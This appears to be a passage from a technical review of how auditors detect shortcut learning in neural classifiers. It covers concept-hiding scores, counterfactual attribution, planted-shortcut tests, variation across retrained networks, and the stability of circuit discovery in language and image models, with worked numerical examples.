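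1. The auditor describes a concept in words, such as "a person smiling". A vision-language model, which can compare pictures with text, finds the 50 images in a collection that fit the description best.
2. The same model compares each square patch of an image with the description and marks the patches that match unusually well. These typically make up about 7% of the image.
3. The method hides the marked patches with one of seven fillings, such as blur, black or random noise. It picks the filling that removes most of the concept according to the vision-language model.
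4. The classifier receives the original and the altered image. The drop in the probability of a class is the concept's effect on that image.

The overall score is the average effect divided by its standard deviation across the images. This keeps erratic measurements from ranking highly, but it can give a serious shortcut a low score. Suppose that hiding a tag lowers the probability from 1 to 0 in a fifth of the images and has no effect in the rest. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the score is 0.5. A concept that changes the probability by only 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, would score 2. An auditor should also look at the average effects.

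Tokas and colleagues tested their scores without planting shortcuts, by comparing them with the effects of blacking out a concept where annotations or a separate segmentation model had located it. On photographs of faces, the rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62 for three classifiers, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. On everyday scenes, it was between 0.26 and 0.34, compared with 0.03 to 0.12. The method is clearly better than TCAV by this standard, though at a correlation of 0.3 many concepts would still be ranked in the wrong order. The test also favours the method, since both hide part of an image and record the change. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this and ran another experiment to address it.

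Covering part of an image with a black or blurred patch adds something new to the image, which could itself disturb a classifier. Clark and colleagues' networks, for example, did slightly worse when they were first shown a watermark. To see how much of the effect comes from the patch, an auditor could cover areas of the same size elsewhere in the image.

The method requires the shortcut to be on the auditor's list and to have a location in the image, so it could not have handled Clark and colleagues' changes in lightness. An auditor can still find unexpected associations with a long ready-made list. Tokas and colleagues examined ten photo-captioning models using a list of 79 everyday objects. In eight of the models, a toaster was among the 20 objects most strongly associated with male words.

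The method is fast enough to repeat on many retrained networks because most of the computation goes into finding and hiding the concepts, which the auditor does only once. In a test with photographs of faces, examining each additional network took 6 seconds on a fast graphics processor, so 100 networks would take about ten minutes.

### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

A search can also start without any list of concepts. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, study classifiers that receive an image and a text together. They call their method counterfactual modality attribution. It uses generative models to propose realistic changes to both inputs and looks for a version that makes the classifier change its answer. The classifier then scores all four combinations of original and edited inputs. If v is the log-odds of the original answer, then

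image effect = v(original image, edited text) − v(edited image, edited text)

text effect = v(edited image, original text) − v(edited image, edited text)

The joint effect is the total change minus the separate image and text effects. Suppose v is 4 for the original pair, 3.5 when only the text is edited, −2 when only the image is edited and −2.5 when both are. The image effect is then 6, the text effect 0.5 and the joint effect 0, so the answer depends mainly on the image. The edits show which part of the image or text to inspect.

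Hasić and colleagues first tried the method on two classifiers, knowing which part of the input each relied on. Each input combined a picture of a handwritten digit with a text record that contained an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to report the digit and the other to report the number. Their method attributed 88% of the first classifier's answers to the image and 89% of the second's to the text. It identified the correct source for all 100 inputs tested with each classifier.

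They ran the same test on an attribution method that multiplies each input value by its gradient. The method reasonably attributed 84% to the image for the classifier trained to report the digit, but it also attributed 77% to the image for the classifier trained to report the number in the text. As with Clark and colleagues' watermark, one part of the input scored high even when the answer depended on another.

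Hasić and colleagues then planted three shortcuts. In 2% of the digit pictures, a small mark in the corner indicated a zero. In 2% of the text records, a line naming a site revealed the digit. In 6% of the chest X-ray cases, which included written reports, a hospital mark indicated an abnormal result. To verify that the classifier relied on a shortcut, the researchers made it conflict with the other evidence and kept only the inputs for which the classifier followed the shortcut. They kept 83% of the inputs with the corner mark, 77% of those with the site line and 97% of those with the hospital mark.

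The method flags an input if its image, text and joint effects are unusual compared with those of a reference group. When set to flag the most unusual tenth, it flagged every input with an image shortcut, 74% of those with the text shortcut and none of those without shortcuts. The overlap between the edits and the planted shortcut was 0.97 for the corner mark, 0.84 for the hospital mark and 1.00 for the site line, where 1 is a perfect match.

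These figures come from very small samples, with at most 15 inputs for each digit shortcut and 10 for the hospital mark. A method that catches 74% of cases on average would still catch all ten about 5% of the time.

The method's larger limitation is that it looks for unusual inputs. Only four of the 100 cases in the X-ray reference group had the hospital mark. If half of the X-rays had the mark, relying on it would be normal for this classifier, and the method might not flag it. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected. Stability selection has roughly the opposite weakness, because it keeps a tag that appears on half the images but may drop a pen mark that appears on three. An auditor might therefore benefit from using both methods.

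Combining them would take a lot of computation. The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so examining 100 inputs with each of 100 retrained networks would take five to eight days.

### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

Most methods for correcting a classifier also require someone to identify the shortcut first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five of them on nine image datasets. Eight of the datasets had only 1,000 images each, with 800 for training. In at least one class, 98% of the images had the same version of the shortcut, which left eight training images as exceptions.

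The resulting faults were easy to overlook. In one dataset, the task was to find breast cancer in microscope images, and the colour of the staining revealed which of two hospitals had supplied the tissue. Hospital and cancer were linked in both the training and validation images, and the network classified 99% of the validation images correctly. On a test set without that link, it classified only 55% correctly.

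Four of the five correction methods need each image they use to be labelled with its version of the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with spectral relevance analysis, which groups images with similar attribution maps. If a network recognises some smiles by the mouth and others by a watermark, these images should form separate groups. The auditor has to recognise what the images in a group have in common, but she does not have to name the watermark in advance.

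This produced no usable labels for four of the nine sets: both sets in which the shortcut for hair colour was the person's gender, one of the two with a watermark and one of the two with hospital colours. Some of the successes required extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have repeated them. The groups also depend on attribution scores, so they may reflect whatever stands out in the images. But Clark and colleagues' results may not fully apply, because Delzer and Bender also used scores from deeper layers of the network.

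The fifth correction method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no labels for the shortcut. It edits each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. Suppose the classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the edit made the watermark bolder. The teacher classifies the person as still not smiling, and the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The teacher should be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a second network trained on balanced data.

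This method gave the best average accuracy across the groups of images in six of the nine sets. In one of the watermark sets, it raised the average from 51% to 80%. In one of the hospital sets, it did not help, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Bender helped to develop the method, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

The procedure also yields a feedback accuracy, its developers' term for the share of edits for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If this share is low, the classifier often changes its answer when the intended feature has stayed the same. An auditor could compute the share for each of many retrained networks without listing possible shortcuts, provided that the generative model can produce the relevant edits.

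The methods differ in what they demand of her:

| Method | Must she name the shortcut in advance? | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting in the shortcut | Yes | A copy of it |
| TCAV | Yes | Example images and access to the network's activations |
| Hiding a concept | Yes | A concept with a location in the image |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | No | A reference group in which the shortcut is rare |
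| Grouping attribution maps | No | Someone who can recognise what a group has in common |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | No | Someone who can classify the edited images |

### Planted shortcuts as a yardstick

An auditor can use planted shortcuts to measure how often her own method fails. She trains a separate network for each shortcut, verifies that it relies on the shortcut, applies her method and counts the misses. If the method misses a share p of such shortcuts, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

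p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 59 shortcuts and no misses, the bound is 4.95%, and 59 is the smallest number that brings it below 5%. With ten shortcuts and no misses, the bound is 26%. One miss among 59 raises it to 7.8%, and the auditor would then need 93 shortcuts in total, with no further misses, to get below 5%.

The calculation requires 59 different shortcuts, chosen at random from a range the researcher has described. Training 59 networks with different seeds on the same hospital tag would show only how reliably the method finds that tag. The researcher must also fix the selection threshold before the test or choose it with a separate set of planted shortcuts, because the bound doesn't hold if the threshold is adjusted until the method catches all 59.

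The auditor needs to test for false alarms as well as misses. The selector based on integrated gradients would probably find all of 59 bright watermarks, because it keeps them whether or not the network relies on them. For each planted shortcut, she therefore needs to train a control network with the same mark spread evenly over the classes, and its answers must not depend on the mark. If the method raises no alarm for 59 such controls, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 5% on its false alarm rate.

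Both limits apply only to shortcuts like those the auditor planted. If she follows Adebayo and colleagues and accepts only networks with a spurious score above 0.85, the result does not cover a network that follows the tag in half of all cases. The type of shortcut matters as much, since methods that found tags and stripes had trouble with a blurred background. Classifiers already in use may have kinds of shortcuts that no experimenter has thought to plant. Suppose the auditor plants 59 tags and her method misses none, but one in ten of the shortcuts she meets in practice resembles the blur, and the method misses all of those. Even if it misses only 5% of the others, its overall miss rate will be 14.5%.

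## Retraining with new random seeds and new data

Clark and colleagues' networks relied on the watermark to different degrees because they were trained on different pictures. Networks can also differ in this way when they share the same training data and design and have almost the same accuracy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The developer can't use accuracy to choose between these models, so incidental choices such as the seed determine which one training returns.

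They illustrate the problem with a standard epidemic model. Its two unknowns are the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. But infections peak at 30% of the population in the first case and at 15% in the second.

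### Equal accuracy, unequal shortcuts

D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on each of several tasks. In one task, the model scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. To measure reliance on gender, they had the model score "a doctor is walking" against "a woman is walking" and against "a man is walking", and repeated this for many other occupations. They then correlated the difference between the two scores with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

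The 100 models did about equally well on the first task, where their scores correlated with human judgments at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation with women's share of employment ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing only the seed produced about as much variation as changing the type of model. Accuracy was only weakly related to measured reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21 in the first task and 0.08 in the second.

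Another experiment used 15 networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, with five seeds for each of three designs. The researchers shifted the time of day of every record and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by amounts that varied between networks, although a network that relied only on the patient's physiology should hardly be affected by these changes. Two networks that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in the patients' records.

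These experiments are strong evidence that reliance varies, because the researchers changed the inputs and observed the outputs. But reliance on some shortcuts hardly varies. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognise skin cancer in photographs. Nearly half of the benign training images contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. When the researchers inserted patches into malignant test images, one type of network classified only 37% of them correctly, with a standard deviation of one percentage point over five runs. Across five types of network and two datasets, the standard deviation of this worst-case accuracy never exceeded two points. All the runs started from pretrained weights, which may have made them more alike.

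D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, which helps to explain the difference. In a structural failure, the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, so any model that maximises accuracy has to use it. The hospital tag is an example, since it agrees with the label more often than the narrowed gap does. In an underspecified failure, a model can be equally accurate without the shortcut. In the kidney study, a network trained without the time stamps did just as well on ordinary test data. When a failure is underspecified, some retrained models will not use the shortcut, so retraining can help to show which kind of failure a developer faces.

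### Attribution scores also change

Most studies of retraining compare attribution scores instead of changing the inputs. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks with different seeds on each of five tabular datasets, and another 500 whose training data differed by a single row. They drew 24 networks from each group, used gradients to score the features for each test case, and counted how many of the top five features two networks shared. As a baseline, they compared the top five features for different test cases within one network. The table gives the fraction of the top five features that were shared.

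| Dataset | Different cases, same network | Same case, new seed | Same case, one training row changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizures | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin dose | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

On the German credit dataset, two networks' lists of the five most important features for the same applicant had, on average, fewer than two features in common. The two networks' explanations for the same applicant were only slightly more alike than one network's explanations for two different applicants.

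However, Black and colleagues also prove that for any classifier with two classes, there is another that gives every input the same label as the first but has almost any chosen gradients, except near the boundary between the classes. To construct it, they take a function with the desired gradients and add a constant in each region, which gives the function the right sign there without changing its gradients. Any edit to an input would have the same effect on the two classifiers' labels, yet a gradient method would rank their features differently. Low overlap in attribution scores may therefore exaggerate differences in reliance.

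Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained groups of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights in one group, the order of the data in another, and the units randomly switched off during training in a third. In a fourth group, they varied all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best in the group and compared attribution scores only where two networks gave the same answer. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between attributions most. The sources' effects differed less on two image datasets.

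On one of these, a collection of small photographs, the networks' accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point around 86%. Yet for up to half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks predicted different classes. This share tends to rise with the number of networks, because an image counts even if only one network's prediction differs from the rest.

Small changes to the data can have a similar effect. Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024), in *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation*, used seven datasets of gene activity with 101 to 289 samples and up to 54,675 genes. They built training sets that differed from one another by 1 to 20 samples, trained four kinds of classifier, and compared the genes each classifier used. Their measure corrects for chance, but with so many genes it is close to the share of genes in common. Averaged over all sizes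 of change, it was between 0.70 and 0.95 for logistic regression with a Lasso penalty and between 0.23 and 0.51 for random forests, while accuracy hardly changed. On the colorectal cancer data, where each classifier used about 20 genes, two versions of the logistic regression shared about 19 genes and two random forests shared about 10.

Much of the loss occurred when the first few samples were changed. Random half-samples differ from each other far more than these training sets did, so selection frequencies from half-samples may spread over many more genes. Some of this instability may be harmless, since a classifier that swaps one gene for a nearly identical one still uses the same information. Checking this would require grouping the genes, as with the five machine columns.

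Scores that summarise a whole dataset can be more stable than scores for single cases. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) correlates networks' attribution scores across image regions to find shortcuts. For two types of image network, most of these correlations were highly stable across random seeds.

### What an ensemble can cure

Black and colleagues propose replacing the single network with an ensemble of several networks that vote. Their selective ensemble gives the most popular answer only if a statistical test shows that its lead over the second most popular is unlikely to be chance. Otherwise it gives no answer. At the usual 5% level, an ensemble of five never answers, because five coin tosses would all match with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%. With ten networks and two classes, at least nine must agree.

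In the experiments, selective ensembles of ten networks never gave conflicting predictions. They abstained on 3% to 6% of cases in most datasets but on 29% in German credit, where single networks' predictions differed on 57% of test cases. Averaging the networks' attribution scores also made the explanations more consistent.

Requiring retrained networks to agree helps against a shortcut that only some of them use. Suppose 30% of the networks follow the hospital tag, and the tag and the bones in a radiograph point to different answers. An ensemble of ten would give no answer about 85% of the time and would almost never follow the tag. But if 95% of the networks follow the tag, the ensemble would give the tag's answer about 91% of the time. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging many models may do worse under new conditions than carefully choosing one.

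### Thirty networks out of a hundred

Suppose the engineer retrains her network 100 times and directly measures which feature each version relies on. Thirty versions rely on the hospital tag and the other 70 on the narrowed gap. The tag's selection frequency is 0.3, below any usual threshold, and the gap's is 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.6 her stable set contains only the gap. That set correctly describes what the training procedure usually produces, but the network the hospital is about to use may be one of the 30 that rely on the tag.

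If that network came from one random run of the same procedure, the chance that it uses the tag is 30%. The chance can be much higher if the developers trained several networks and kept the most accurate. Suppose they trained five, and networks that use the tag always score higher on test images from the same hospital. They would then choose a network that uses the tag whenever at least one of the five does, which happens 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Choosing by accuracy would probably matter less in the BERT experiments, where the correlations were weak.

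Stability selection uses a high threshold because a researcher looking for genes wants to avoid false leads, but for an auditor, missing a shortcut is worse. She should therefore keep two lists, one of features that nearly every retrained network uses and one of features that only some use. For the second list, she might set the threshold at 10% of runs. In the earlier example, where the selector picks 28 of 1,000 features, an irrelevant feature has about a 2.8% chance of being selected in each run. If the runs were independent, its chance of being selected at least once in 100 runs would be about 94%, but its chance of being selected ten or more times would be less than 0.1%.

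Runs on halves of the same dataset are not independent, and the bounds on false selections do not hold for thresholds this low. The features on the second list are therefore only candidates for further testing. For each one, the engineer can change the feature in a set of inputs and see whether the deployed network's outputs change, as in the pasting test for the tag. This requires no retraining, so ruling out a false alarm takes little work. D'Amour and colleagues likewise conclude that the result of such a test describes an individual trained model, not the procedure that produced it.

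Another option is to report the distribution of each feature's importance across many good models. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) describes a method that draws bootstrap samples, finds all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one on each sample, and computes every feature's importance in each model. For the tag, the distribution would show one group of models with high importance and a larger group with almost none. Finding every good model is possible for some simple model types, such as small decision trees, but generally not for neural networks. Apicella and colleagues instead train repeatedly and advise reporting how often each feature ranks among the most important. In their experiments, this selection frequency would cover changes of seed but not of data.

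### What cheaper versions leave out

Retraining 100 times is trivial for the Lasso and manageable for small networks, of which Apicella and colleagues trained 8,000. A developer who can barely afford to train a large network once cannot afford the equivalent of 50 full trainings.

One way to save compute is to repeat only the stages of training that need less of it, as D'Amour and colleagues did when they fine-tuned each of their five BERT models 20 times. Their statistics imply that pretraining accounted for about 30% of the variation in the gender measure on the sentence task and about 26% on the pronoun task. Fine-tuning a single pretrained model 20 times would not have revealed this variation.

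Retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, takes much less computation. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced this method, called deep feature reweighting, to correct shortcuts. It freezes the rest of the network and refits the last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. An auditor could adapt it for stability selection by running her images through the frozen network once, storing the activations, and fitting a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty to each of 100 half-samples. A probe works similarly, except that it may predict something other than the label, such as whether a tag is present.

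Freezing the features removes most of the variation that retraining would reveal. The logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so the seed no longer matters, and every run uses the features that one network learned. The auditor cannot find out whether other networks would have learned different features. A tag that 30 of 100 fully retrained networks use might have a frequency near 1 if the frozen network has a strong tag detector, and near 0 if it has none.

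The frequencies also do not show what the deployed network relies on, because its own last layer may combine the features differently. When Le and colleagues applied deep feature reweighting to their skin cancer network, its accuracy on malignant images with a patch rose from 37% to 71%. They also measured what fraction of the image area each internal unit responded to was on the patch. The average was 0.40 before reweighting and 0.39 after. This measure uses attribution maps and may share their faults, but the result suggests that the same features can support both a classifier that misses most of these cancers and one that finds most of them. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) warns that a different last layer may recover information that seemed to be missing. A successful probe is therefore evidence that a network encodes a feature, but not that the network relies on it.

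A new last layer also cannot recover an intended feature that the earlier layers failed to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simple network, the shortcut competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it. In trained image networks, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that early layers contribute most to encoding the shortcut and later layers to losing the intended feature, although the pattern varied considerably between datasets and network designs. If the narrowed gap never appears among the selected features, the auditor cannot tell whether the task makes it hard to learn or this particular network failed to learn it.

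She might instead retrain a simpler kind of model in full, but its explanations may not apply to the original model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35% of them, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5, and most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models. The stable features of a linear stand-in may therefore be poor evidence of which features a neural network relies on, even if the two models always make the same predictions.

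If the auditor only wants to know whether a shortcut ever appears, a few full retrainings can reveal what these substitutes miss. If 30% of retrained networks use the tag, nine retrainings will include at least one of them 96% of the time. For a shortcut that only 5% of networks use, she would need 59 retrainings to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

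## Resampling the search for circuits inside a model

An auditor who cannot retrain a network can leave it unchanged and resample the examples she uses to examine it. The result describes the network that the hospital will use. In this version of stability selection, the features are parts of the network, and the base selector is a search for a circuit, the small part of the network that researchers think produces a particular behaviour.

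### How the search works

Researchers have developed these searches mainly on language models with short artificial tasks. In one of them, the model has to complete "Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave a book to". The researchers treat the model as a graph. An edge carries the output of one component to a later component that reads it. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges when described in this way. A typical search has five steps:

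1. Run the model on the normal prompt and on a corrupted one, in which the second "Ben" becomes "Carl" and "Anna" is no longer the obvious answer.
2. Run the normal prompt again, but replace the signal on one edge with the signal from the corrupted run. This is called patching.
3. Measure how much the model's preference for "Anna" over "Ben" changes. The change is the edge's score on this prompt.
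4. Average the edge's scores over many prompts.
5. Keep the edges with the largest averages.

Exact patching takes at least one run for every edge and prompt, so most researchers use gradients to estimate all the scores at once. A popular method, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted prompt and the normal one.

The choice of corruption decides what the search can find. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, want circuits that recognise objects in photographs, so they corrupt each photograph by cutting out the object and filling the gap with plausible background. The rest of the background is the same in both versions, so patching an edge that carries only background information changes nothing, and the search drops the edge. But if the engineer erased the knee joint and left the hospital tag in place, the edges that carry information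 about the tag would score close to zero in every resample, however much her network relied on it. To find the tag this way, she would have to erase it, so she would already have to suspect that the network used it.

### A hundred bootstraps

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the search on each. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of the newer Llama-3.2-1B, one trained further to follow instructions. They used three tasks: the one with names, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and choosing a year later than a given one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either.

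The mean overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was higher when the researchers generated new sets of prompts (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799).

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama, instructed | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
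| Names | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama, instructed | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama, instructed | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The agreement task, which had no paraphrases, raises the bootstrap average. In the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

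Redrawing the same prompts changed the circuit more than rewording them did, which is surprising. Méloux and colleagues attribute the low overlap under the bootstrap to scores that vary from prompt to prompt, so the average depends on which prompts are in the sample. That may be only part of the reason. On the names task, the Llama circuits from bootstrap samples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from newly generated prompts. Repeating some prompts and omitting others should not make circuits so much worse, so the two experiments probably differed in other ways. The low overlap under the bootstrap is therefore better supported than the contrast with paraphrasing.

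With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean, and with a fast gradient estimate it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Two edges whose true averages differ by 5% will then often swap ranks when the prompts are resampled, which changes the circuit if the cut-off falls between them.

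Small circuits make the overlap look worse. Some of the circuits in the instructed Llama model had only six edges, and replacing one of them lowers the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only the last row of the table meets that standard. The standard measures only repeatability, so a circuit that relies on a shortcut can meet it as well as one that relies on an intended feature.

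Selection frequencies for single edges are more informative than an average overlap. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings and collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 17 of those appeared in at least 60% of the circuits. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses the same idea as a selection rule and keeps only the edges found under all 25 settings of a search, which left 625 edges in one example. The rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of removing it was only 0.29, so a stable edge need not matter much to the output. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a milder filter that uses the bootstrap to discard edges whose scores change sign between samples.

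### A better estimate, and one template at a time

Part of the instability comes from the gradient estimates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a better estimate, called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient. CEAP instead divides the path from the corrupted to the normal prompt into steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the signal during that step, and adds up the results.

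Suppose the signal rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 0, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 10. CEAP gives the edge a score of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, which matches its effect on the output. EAP-IG gives it 1 × 5 = 5, because it doesn't account for how little the signal moved while the output was sensitive to it. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, CEAP always ranks them by the size of their effects, and that EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

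They then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and ran both methods on each, using four models and the same three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's did, or more. They did not reproduce the models' behaviour consistently better than EAP-IG's, so CEAP mainly improves repeatability.

Wu and colleagues searched each template (a sentence pattern with blanks for the names or nouns) separately. They had found that a model uses different circuits for different templates of the same task. When they searched for a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small's agreement task, the circuits fell into two groups of templates with almost no overlap between them. In one case, they used the circuit found for a sentence about senators on a sentence about teachers, and it pushed the model towards a singular verb when the correct one was plural. The two sentences'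 circuits had an overlap of 0.126.

These results may be compatible with an overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts and did not paraphrase the agreement task. An average over many templates can be stable even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because there are endless ways to phrase it.

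The engineer has a similar reason to search tagged and untagged radiographs separately. If her network uses a different circuit for each kind, a search on the pooled images will dilute the signal from both, and the mix of the two will vary from one resample to the next.

### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with low overlap may still compute the answer in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but edges found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

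To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. They first removed components directly and confirmed that, in six of the models, the two rules relied on different components. In those six, the circuit search and the follow-up tests both detected the difference.

A network often has several routes to the same answer, and each run of the search may keep a different one. The edges that carry the tag could then all fall below the threshold, like the five columns that identified the X-ray machine. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges selected in most runs. This finds the common core but would miss such a shortcut unless the auditor first grouped interchangeable edges, for instance by testing whether one can replace another.

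### Stability selection with a certificate

The method closest to stability selection is by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*. It can use any circuit search as its base selector. In their main experiments with images, the network is ResNet-101, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They examine 3,840 of its internal units, using 50 photographs of one class at a time:

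1. Delete each photograph with a probability of 0.6, which leaves 20 on average.
2. Score every unit on the remaining photographs and keep the highest-scoring share in each layer.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and compute each unit's selection frequency.
4. Certify the unit as "in" if a statistical test shows that its frequency is above 0.95, and as "out" if the test shows that it is below 0.05. Otherwise, abstain.

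The certified circuit consists of the units that are "in". Because the network never changes, the program scores each photograph once, then recombines the scores for each resample. All 1,000 resamples took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single search.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem limits false selections. Anani and colleagues' theorem instead concerns changes to the set of photographs. An edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph. The theorem states that, with 99.9% confidence in these experiments, no certified decision changes after up to r edits, where

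r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here τ is the threshold, p is the deletion probability, and the brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r is 1 and the guarantee covers a change to one photograph out of 50.

The formula holds because replacing one photograph affects only the resamples that keep it, which are 40% of the total. A unit's selection frequency of 0.95 can therefore fall no lower than 0.55, so the search still selects the unit in most resamples. Replacing two photographs affects the 64% of resamples that keep at least one of them, so the frequency could fall to 0.31.

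This argument also reveals a gap between the theorem and its proof. The theorem states that the certified decision will not change, but the proof in the appendix establishes only that the majority decision will not. A frequency of 0.55 is still a majority but is below the 0.95 threshold, so the method could abstain on a unit it had previously certified.

Higher deletion rates give larger radii. For one language task, Anani and colleagues report r = 59 with a deletion rate of 0.99. They searched with 100 prompts, so the average resample would contain one prompt and 37% of resamples would be empty. No edge could then reach a frequency of 0.95 unless the program returned a circuit for an empty resample or drew again. Drawing again would change the sampling scheme that the proof assumes. The same radius is more convincing for photographs, where they also tested it with 1,000 images per class,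 so that the average resample keeps ten.

None of this limits the number of irrelevant units in a circuit. An auditor could obtain such a limit from Shah and Samworth's theorem by using complementary halves of the photographs, but it would be weak for the ImageNet circuits, which worked best with 70% of the units when uncertified. At that rate and a threshold of 0.95, the limit on the number of rarely selected units that pass is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, of the number in a typical single search. For the later-year task, where the best uncertified circuit had 4% of the edges, the figure would be about 4%.

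### Smaller circuits that score higher

To test a circuit, Anani and colleagues switch off all other units and count how often the network still gives the right class. The table shows the best score over all circuit sizes for ResNet-101, with the share of units in brackets. They found every circuit using ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Test photographs | Whole network | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit |
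|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) |
| New contexts, poses and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 (40%) | 0.93 (27%) |
| Chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) |
| Blurred | 0.57 | 0.72 (70%) | 0.92 (42%) |
| Objects outside the 1,000 classes | 0.81 | 0.93 (70%) | 0.98 (42%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and score higher in every row. The high threshold contributes to this. When Anani and colleagues instead kept every unit selected in more than half of the same 1,000 resamples, the circuits scored better than the uncertified ones but clearly worse than the certified ones.

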